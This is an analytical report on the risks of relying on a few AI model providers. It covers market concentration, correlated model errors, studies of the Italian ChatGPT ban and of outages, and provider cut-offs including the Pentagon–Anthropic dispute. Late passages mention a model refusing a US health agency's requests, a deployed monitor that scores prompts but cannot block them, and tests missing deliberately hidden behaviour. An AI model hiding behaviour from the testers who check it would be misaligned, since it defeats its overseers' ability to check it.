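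In the British survey, 40% of firms rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

### Health care, government and software

Outside finance, most official figures show how many organisations use AI but not whether they use the same model. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) breaks business use down by technology, business area, frequency and spending, none of which shows whether firms share a provider.

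Many hospitals could come to depend on the same AI models because one supplier of patient-records software chose them. The US health department's technology office reported in 2025 that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their records software, and that most of these got it from the software's maker. Predictive AI, which might estimate a patient's risk of infection, often runs on small specialised models that no chatbot company could withdraw. But records companies are also adding general-purpose models. Epic, one of the largest, announced in 2023 that it would add OpenAI's models to its software through Microsoft's cloud.

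Governments buy centrally, which can spread a model through many offices quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered US federal agencies their AI tools for a dollar or less. These prices make it easy for an agency to try all three, but they don't show which one its staff came to rely on. A central decision can also end the use of a provider across many offices. In February 2026 President Trump instructed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

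Many software developers use the same few model families. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 81% of those who answered a question about models had used OpenAI's GPT models in the past year, and 43% had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The respondents were volunteers, and many had evidently used both.

Losing access to a model is more likely to break software that calls the model as it runs than software that developers wrote with the model's help. If a company used Claude to write its payroll program, the program will still run without Claude, though bugs may take longer to fix. But a program that sends each payslip to Claude for checking may stop. Figures on AI-assisted programming mostly cover the use of models to write software, so they are a poor guide to how many products would fail.

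Providers' customer counts also don't measure how much each customer depends on the model. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). That number could include both a bank that has rebuilt its fraud department around Claude and a florist that uses it to write captions.

### Why a concentration index can mislead

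Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Suppose that four AI providers, A, B, C and D, have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market:

**40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000**

Squaring market shares gives large suppliers extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

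Competition authorities use the Herfindahl index to judge how much power suppliers might have over prices. It is less useful for judging what happens when a supplier becomes unavailable, because it measures only concentration. The Financial Stability Board (2025) lists concentration as one of three vulnerabilities in finance's reliance on a few AI suppliers, along with criticality (how much firms need the service) and substitutability (how easily they could replace it).

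Market share doesn't show how many firms depend on a provider, or how heavily. Suppose a market has 100 firms of equal size, and provider A has a 40% share. This could mean that 40 firms use only A and have no backup. It could also mean that every firm spends 40% of its AI budget on A, which handles its most important task, and divides the rest among B, C and D for smaller jobs. If A became unavailable, 40 firms would lose all their AI services in the first case, while all 100 would lose the provider of their most important task in the second.

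| How the 100 firms use the providers | Index | Firms whose main task stops if A disappears |
|---|---|---|
| One provider each, no spares | 3,000 | 40 |
| A first for everyone, and every spare works | 3,000 | 0 |
| A first for everyone, and half the spares work | 3,000 | 50 |
| A first for everyone, and no spare works | 3,000 | 100 |

When every firm has the same first-choice provider, more than 60% of the backups have to work before the firms are safer as a group than if each had relied on one provider. An untested backup may well fail. Instructions that a firm wrote for its first-choice provider may produce worse answers from the backup, or the backup's safety classifiers may block requests that the first provider's allowed.

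Even good backups might fail if everyone switched to them at the same time. B, C and D together have 60% of the market, so they would immediately need about two-thirds more capacity to take over all of A's work. A firm that tested its backup under normal demand would not have discovered this problem.

The score also depends on what counts as one supplier. A market split equally among three software companies scores about 3,333, but if all three build on the same model, the score at the model layer is 10,000. For measuring the power of governments, it may make sense to group suppliers by country. If A, B and C are American and D is Chinese, the index by country is 90² + 10², or 8,200. That figure would greatly overstate the reach of the June 2026 order, but it would fit an order that applied to every American provider.

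### Shared mistakes and shared loss of service

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field planted with the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail.

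In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human judge, who is less accurate. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. A human judge would give it an independent opinion and might spot a good applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used human judges.

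*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines how shared AI systems affect the people they assess, such as job applicants. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000. If they use the same system on the same information, all three will wrongly reject 100 in 1,000. The paper compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance. Sharing training data reliably made these failures more common. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task.

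Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, picking among them at random would produce agreement only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Those models are now more than a year old, and the correlation among today's models may differ.

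Most of this research is about bad decisions, whereas using a kill switch cuts off service. An arrangement that protects against one of these problems may do nothing about the other.

| Arrangement | Risk of shared mistakes | Risk of shared loss of service |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms use the same hosted model | High | High |
| Two firms run their own copies of one open-weight model | High | Low |
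| Two firms use hosted models from different providers | Often still considerable | Low, unless they share a cloud or one order covers both |

Shared mistakes matter most when organisations make similar decisions, such as lending to the same people, but withdrawing a model affects organisations that have nothing else in common. A bank that uses the model to detect fraud and a hospital that uses it to write letters wouldn't repeat each other's errors, but they would lose access at the same moment. In November 2026, the European Central Bank similarly found that financial institutions using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

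Kleinberg and Raghavan's point about incentives seems to apply here too. Each firm has good reason to choose the model that works best for it, but little incentive to consider that its choice makes a general failure slightly worse. A bank might feel safer with the most popular model, since managers at many other firms would be in the same position if it failed.

Models that share a weakness could also become unavailable at the same time. If the US government had withdrawn every model that could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, many customers would have lost both their main model and their backup.

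### How far firms have already spread their use

Many firms rely on more than one provider. In the Cambridge survey, the 325 firms that used any general-purpose model named the ten listed providers 896 times, or about 2.8 providers per firm. The totals for OpenAI and Google are so large that at least 38% of all respondents must have used both.

Some large European companies deliberately mix models from different countries. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen along with several American and European ones. Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral, DeepSeek and Dataiku. This mix offers some protection even against an order that covers every provider in one country.

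The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in 2026 that 81% of the large companies it surveyed used three or more model families. That figure includes models the companies were only testing, and the firm has invested in OpenAI and many other AI companies. The finding is a reason for official surveys to properly measure how many model families companies use, but it shouldn't carry much weight until they do.

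Even a reliable count would not show how well protected these companies are. A company may use GPT for customer service, Claude for programming and Gemini for searching documents because each suits its task. It then depends on all three, and unless it has tested Claude on customer service, it doesn't know whether Claude could replace GPT there. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that before the June withdrawal almost nobody took seriously the idea that the United States could cut off access. If he is right, few companies would have chosen their second provider with a withdrawal in mind.

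Still, switching is easy for many everyday tasks. An employee can paste a long email into another chatbot for a summary. A business can often move to another model from the same provider just as easily, as many Fable 5 customers did. Moving to another provider takes more work, but someone could do it in an afternoon for a tool that suggests headlines. A bank would need to be far more careful when replacing a model that helps decide who gets a loan.

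British financial firms rated more of their AI systems as highly material in 2026 than in 2024, and outside suppliers provided more than half of these. Their share of all AI systems still fell from 16% to about 7%, because firms had added so many minor ones. Most of the systems in the survey could therefore probably stop for a while without serious trouble. People also still make most of the important decisions. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as trading or starting payments.

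## What happens to people and organisations when a model goes away?

In the studies done so far, people who suddenly lost a model mostly got a little less done, put some tasks off and found other ways to do the rest. The losses of access lasted from under an hour to four weeks, and most involved chatbots that helped people with their own work. The studies report no measured case of serious harm to an essential service, such as a hospital or a payment system, but none of them looked for one, so they don't show that such harm is unlikely.

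### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after responding to the authority's concerns. The ban affected everyone in Italy at once, for reasons unrelated to their work, while people in neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT. Researchers can therefore estimate the ban's effect by subtracting the change in output in the other countries from the change in Italy over the same days, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

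Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to GitHub's public activity records for just over 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. Italian developers' releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to install, fell by about 50% on the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The drop was small in absolute terms, because only about 2.4% of developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release on an average day. Halving that rate meant about 12 fewer releases a day per 1,000 of these developers. Those who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

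The two economists later replaced this draft with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, except that developers closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks). Without ChatGPT, developers with newer accounts were more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

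One possible reason is that ChatGPT was wasting beginners' time. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study of 517 programming questions in which ChatGPT got 52% of the answers wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. It may also have distracted people. The GitHub data can't separate these explanations, and we can learn little from either about today's models, which make far fewer mistakes in code.

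Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found nearly the opposite.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
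| Main measure of output | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | How many contributions a developer made that week |
| Who counts as inexperienced | The half with accounts from 2017 or later | The quarter with the newest accounts |
| Overall result | No significant change in output | Output fell 6.4% |
| Result for the inexperienced | More output, and better | Output fell 15.2% |

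Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to time. Software development goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so a few days may be too short to show the effect of losing access. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their data Italian output was already 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. Output was close to normal in the next two weeks and about 7% lower in the fourth.

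The way each team measured output may matter more. If a developer normally saves ten changes a day and saves only five during the ban, the daily yes-or-no measure shows no difference, while a count shows a fall of half. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they also counted actions. The teams also compared Italy with different countries and defined inexperience differently. An account opened in 2017 was six years old at the time of the ban, so one team's "less experienced" group included many people the other would have called intermediate. Even so, it is hard to see why beginners did better in one study and much worse in the other. The effect on total output was probably so small that whether a study detected it depended on the method.

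Neither team knew which developers had been using ChatGPT, so both averages included people who lost nothing as well as those who lost a daily tool. If a quarter of the developers relied on it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among those who did.

Some Italians also kept their access. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's country, jumped after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Honest users looked for ways round the block, as banned criminals do, and those who succeeded made the ban look less harmful than it was. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that developers could still use two other chatbots, Claude and Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe yet. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in projects whose languages Copilot supported and in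 those it didn't, which suggests that few people switched to it.

The ban also affected financial analysts. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran analysts' writing through AI-text detectors and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is more convincing than most because both groups had the same company news to work from.

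An early draft by the same team, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. That figure reflects the losses investors expected, perhaps from a much longer ban, and is weak evidence of how much work the companies lost in four weeks.

The productivity gains claimed for AI are a poor guide to the damage a cut-off would do. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in experiments at real workplaces, with generally smaller gains in natural experiments such as the Italian ban. Trials usually give people a task that suits the tool, whereas a ban also affects people who seldom used it.

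### Markets during an outage

Outages are much shorter than the Italian ban but far more common, and stock exchanges record trading minute by minute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, therefore used outages to test whether investors relied on ChatGPT. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Lee reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news, and for companies owned by institutions that buy and sell frequently.

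*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar fall of 5.6% in trading by small investors. The result held after the analysis excluded days with company news, days with major economic announcements and outages shorter than half an hour.

Neither study had data on who was using ChatGPT. A fall in trading is also not necessarily a loss, since an investor who waits an hour to buy a share may pay the same price. But Cheng and colleagues find that ChatGPT helps share prices reflect information about companies in the long run, so frequent outages might make markets slightly worse at pricing shares. Cheng told Lee that fears of one tool's failure shutting down the market were unwarranted, because large institutions also use rivals such as Claude and Gemini. That seems right for a fault at one company, but it is less reassuring if several models fail at once.

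Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied an area of finance where AI's role in writing software can be separated from its role in running it. People who trade cryptocurrency automatically on Ethereum publish their trading programs on this public blockchain, which records both the publication and every later trade. Wu compared these records with outages at Anthropic and OpenAI from January 2025 to October 2026.

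On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer operators than usual published a new trading program. The number was slightly below normal the next day, down by a third again on the second day after the outage, and somewhat above normal on the third, though the slight dip and the final rise could both be chance. Wu's explanation is that programs in final testing miss that day's release, while those still being written miss a release a day or two later. Over the four days operators published about 15% less than usual, but the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%. The same operators published other kinds of program at roughly the usual rate, which makes it less likely that something other than the AI outage was slowing them down.

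Trading programs already in use kept running normally. They almost certainly didn't depend on a hosted model, because they compete in milliseconds and a model takes seconds to reply. A company whose AI agents process its invoices therefore can't conclude that those agents would keep working if their model became unavailable.

When a borrower's collateral loses too much value, trading programs can repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount. In Wu's largest sample, these liquidations ran at about half the normal rate during outages, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. Wu leaves the reason open. Liquidations depend on sudden price movements, so the outages may have happened when prices were stable.

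### Giving up language models for four days

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can't use a model. They asked heavy users in South Korea to work without language models for four working days. Each time participants felt the urge to use one, they recorded in an online diary what they had wanted to ask and how they would manage instead. The researchers interviewed them afterwards. Ten people completed the study: six students, a junior software developer, an English tutor, a content creator and a DJ. Seven of them normally used a model more than 15 times a day.

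Some work stopped. One student gave up organising information, which she usually had a model do, and another put tasks off until the study was over. The DJ wanted details of some equipment but found that looking them up took too long to be worth it. Other work continued to a lower standard. A student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor decided that her English didn't have to be perfect.

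Most participants went back to search engines, which they now found laborious because they had to think of the right keywords and try several times. Some reluctantly asked other people, and two of them found people more helpful than the models. One participant avoided asking for fear of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Participants had often underestimated how long their work would take, and the tutor rearranged her schedule or worked overtime.

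Several of them understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt the result was really theirs. But they also came to see language models as unavoidable. They thought anyone who stopped using them would fall behind, and one said that even his professor had told him to use one to get paperwork over with.

The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, and the researchers chose people who already depended heavily on the tools. The loss probably looked milder than a real one because participants knew it would last only four days, so they could postpone tasks with little trouble, and because they could choose whether to take part. One student said she would have refused if a programming assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

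### Do people lose the skills they would need?

If people forget how to do a job without a model, or never learn, a cut-off will do more damage the longer they have used the model. All ten participants in the diary study thought language models had held back their skills. The junior developer, who habitually copied code back and forth without fully understanding it, described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". These are self-assessments, and the researchers did not test anyone's abilities.

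In an experiment by Bastani and others, cited by Bonabi and colleagues, learners who had practised with a language model did significantly worse on an exam without it than learners who had never had the model. Programmers who learned their trade with an AI assistant might have similar trouble when they lose it. In the Italian data, the newest developers had not fully returned to their earlier output four weeks after ChatGPT came back, which Bonabi and colleagues suggest may reflect over-reliance.

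However, Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept working at their faster pace, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. The Italian developers also took up about 8% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although that estimate is less certain than the one for output. If ChatGPT had been helping them learn, losing it would have reduced their future skills as well as their present ones.

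The difference may depend on what people let the model do. A support worker who reads a suggested reply hundreds of times will probably remember how to answer that kind of question, while a student who pastes in finished code may remember nothing. People who supervise an agent that does the whole job have even less to learn from, so the encouraging result for support workers may not hold for them.

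### What outage records show

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses providers' public reports of service failures to study how eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI fail and recover. Its dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), ends in August 2024, before most companies used AI agents.

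Wu's archive is more recent and much larger, with 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of models, cloud services and programming tools. Wu separately counted disruptions at 17 model makers that affected software developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these, averaging 2.8 hours, and OpenAI had 175, averaging 5.1 hours. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, at least one of the 17 companies was having such a disruption about 14% of the time.

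In Wu's archive, 95% of status reports don't say what went wrong. Where companies named a cause, the most common was a fault at a cloud supplier (27%), followed by the companies' own updates and too much demand.

The length of an incident can be a poor guide to its seriousness. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) records a problem that lasted almost a week, which would place it among the longest Claude incidents of the year. Claude had disappeared from Excel, Word and PowerPoint for some people who used a personal Microsoft account, but its main services were unaffected, and Anthropic told those people to try the web versions of the programs. The shorter failures that OpenAI (2026) described in July interrupted people's work far more.

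| Date in 2026 | What failed | Duration | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its programming agent Codex, for some users | 6 hours 42 minutes | Failed network maintenance at a supplier |
| 25 July | The same three services, for some users | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes | An incompatible configuration update |
| 24–30 November | Claude's add-in for Microsoft Office, for some personal accounts | 164 hours 37 minutes | None given at first |

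Services began to recover three and a half hours into the July 23 outage, but the supplier's automatic defences against cyberattacks then caused a second wave of network trouble.

Several models can also fail at the same time. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. Oh and colleagues note that news coverage afterwards dwelt on how much office workers had come to rely on ChatGPT. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok all had problems. The National CIO Review's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* reports that complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a site where users report faults, peaked at over 37,000 and fell below 1,500 within about an hour. Microsoft's cloud was also having problems, but nobody has confirmed a shared cause.

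Complaint counts are as hard to interpret as outage hours. Users filed almost 315,000 reports about Claude in the first three months of 2026, compared with nearly none in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Part of that increase came from Claude's rapid growth, since a service with few users gets few complaints however often it fails. The count also combines people who lost a day's work with people who waited ten minutes and tried again.

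### From a short outage to a long withdrawal

People in these studies coped partly by waiting, which works only if the model comes back soon. Suppose the hospital with the discharge-letter software sends 120 letters a day. A doctor needs two minutes to check a letter the model drafted and ten minutes to write one by hand. The doctors together normally spend four hours a day on letters, and in an emergency they can find six more. Without the model, those ten hours are enough for 60 letters, so the other 60 have to wait.

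If the model returns the next day, the doctors can clear the backlog with two extra hours of checking. If it returns after four weeks, 1,680 letters are late, and some family doctors have gone weeks without knowing what treatment their patients had. If it never returns, the backlog keeps growing until the hospital finds another model or hires more people. A study of only the first day would miss these longer delays.

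People also have time to adapt during a long withdrawal, which these invented numbers don't account for. The hospital might shorten its letters or switch to another model within a week. The Italian ban is the best evidence on a loss of that length, since nobody knew at the start when it would end, and it shows no steady decline in output over the four weeks. But developers in 2023 had been using ChatGPT for four months at most, and had written code without it for years. The June 2026 withdrawal is also a weak test, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

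A cut-off could do more damage when agents are involved, and studies of chatbots would miss this. Someone using a chatbot notices at once when it fails and can continue more slowly, but when an agent that does a whole job fails, the work may stop completely, perhaps halfway through, and there may be nobody on duty who knows how to finish it. Wu's archive covers outages of programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex, but the study counts the trading programs people published and doesn't show what happened to tasks that agents had already begun.

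Serious harm at a hospital or bank might also barely appear in the kinds of records researchers have used so far. A provider's status page shows when its servers returned errors, but not whether a ward sent a patient home without a discharge letter or a bank held up a payment because its fraud checks had stopped. The hospital or bank would have that information in its own files, but might not want to publish it.

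## For what other purposes is access cut off?

Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and many other cut-offs also have little to do with dangerous use. Providers have cut off competitors and also companies from countries they distrust, and they have removed models that people were still using. In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using a supplier. Customers can usually avoid a ban for misuse by following the rules, but they have much less control over these decisions.

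| Who lost access | Reason given | Notice | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in China, July 2024 | OpenAI did not support their country | About two weeks | Microsoft's cloud for some, or a Chinese model |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | A reported takeover by OpenAI, and scarce computing power | Under five days | Its users could bring their own Anthropic keys |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Breach of Anthropic's terms | None announced | Access for benchmarking and safety tests continued |
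| ChatGPT users who preferred GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it | None | Complaints, which brought it back for subscribers |
| Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | National security | None announced | None without a change of owner |
| US federal agencies, February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Up to six months for the Pentagon, none for many others | Anthropic sued |

### Competitors

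Windsurf makes a programming assistant that ran on a Claude model by default. Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of the short notice and feared that the decision would harm others too.

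*AI Neutrality* (2026) points to competition as a further motive, since Anthropic's own Claude Code is a rival to Windsurf. A model maker that also sells applications has a reason to treat rival applications badly, whoever owns them. Windsurf's users lost Claude because of a proposed takeover in which they had no say, and the takeover then fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July 2025, and Windsurf soon regained access to Claude.

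Anthropic then cut off OpenAI itself. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code while testing GPT-5, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. Those terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used its access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI's tests compared the two companies' models on programming, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

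Anthropic said it would keep allowing OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is valuable because a rival laboratory is one of the few organisations with the skill to find serious faults in a model. But the same test can show OpenAI both where Claude is unsafe and where GPT-5 needs to improve to beat it, and Anthropic decides whether to treat that test as safety evaluation or as competitive research.

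### Country and ownership

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China and other places where it did not offer its API, warning that it would block their traffic from 9 July. In a sense it was only enforcing an old rule, since it had never officially served them. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Zhipu, immediately offered to help the developers switch to their own models. Microsoft said that its separate OpenAI service for Chinese customers would continue, so whether developers lost access depended partly on which company they had bought it from.

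On 5 September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it does not serve, such as China, wherever the organisation itself operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's armed forces or train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

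This rule treats ownership as evidence of danger, so it cuts off a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore along with a military contractor. It also relies on customers telling the truth about who owns them. The following summer, Alibaba was using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, which suggests that the rule is better at keeping out companies that obey it than the companies it was mainly written for.

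### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others liked its warmer manner and felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

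On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. The model remained available through the API at first, which helped developers more than people who only knew how to use the chat window.

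OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because many users complained loudly, not because a law or contract required it. Complaining would not work for a clinic that was the only customer using an old model for some unusual task.

### Could Anthropic switch off the Pentagon's Claude?

The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic partly because it feared that the company could stop the service at a bad moment. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused.

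The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how quickly the civilian agencies obeyed President Trump's instruction to stop using Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once. The health department announced that it was disabling the model, and on 2 March, three days after the president's post, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been more useful before the cutoff.

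The Pentagon had up to six months to switch to another supplier. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to keep providing models at nominal cost until the switch was complete. The military therefore kept the product for months while officially calling it a risk to national security.

The argument about a kill switch began with a memo in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. One reason for this fear was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the conversation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding,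 and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

Anthropic answered that it had no such switch. It told an appeals court in April that it could neither see nor control a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). According to evidence in the California case, after Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The military version includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. An update means replacing the whole model with a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it.

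Agencies that used the ordinary commercial version had less independence. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the version with Anthropic's normal safeguards. The agency had to rely on Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem, which they did.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, ruling it unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She found Anthropic's evidence undisputed. The government had dropped its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, arguing instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic with future versions. At a March hearing, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, Lin had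 asked why anyone would suspect a company of planning to build in a kill switch because it questioned how the military used its product.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second, broader law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports the government's argument that Claude might contain restrictions the military did not know about. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the law did not require a bad motive. In answer to the point about the missing switch, it said that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic's training shapes how each new version behaves.

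Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She also warned that any supplier replacing Anthropic would face the same threat if it ever refused a demand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it was likely to grant the request.

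The two courts disagree about the law much more than about the technology. Both accounts are consistent with a supplier that cannot stop the model in use today but can decide what next year's model will refuse to do, or whether to deliver it. This is a far weaker power than a provider has over an ordinary hosted model, because the customer has months to react. It still matters when models improve so quickly that last year's version is soon outdated. Testing each new version would reduce the risk, and Lin noted that nothing in the Pentagon's record explained why its own tests would not be enough. However, tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

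Anthropic says the designation has also cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In this dispute, the Pentagon could do at least as much damage by leaving as its supplier could by refusing service.

### How other governments reacted in June 2026

After Washington's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign governments worried that their hospitals and companies could lose a model because of a decision in a country where they had no vote. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it relies on. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that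 the Commission was still assessing the practical effects.

Three days after the withdrawal, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published the note *Dependence Day?* (2026), which gives earlier examples of American services becoming unavailable for political reasons. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. In 2019 the software company Adobe moved to suspend its services in Venezuela because of a US executive order, but it later obtained a licence to continue. The Council considered a large or long cut-off of office software and cloud hosting unlikely, but thought the June order had made the general risk much more concrete.

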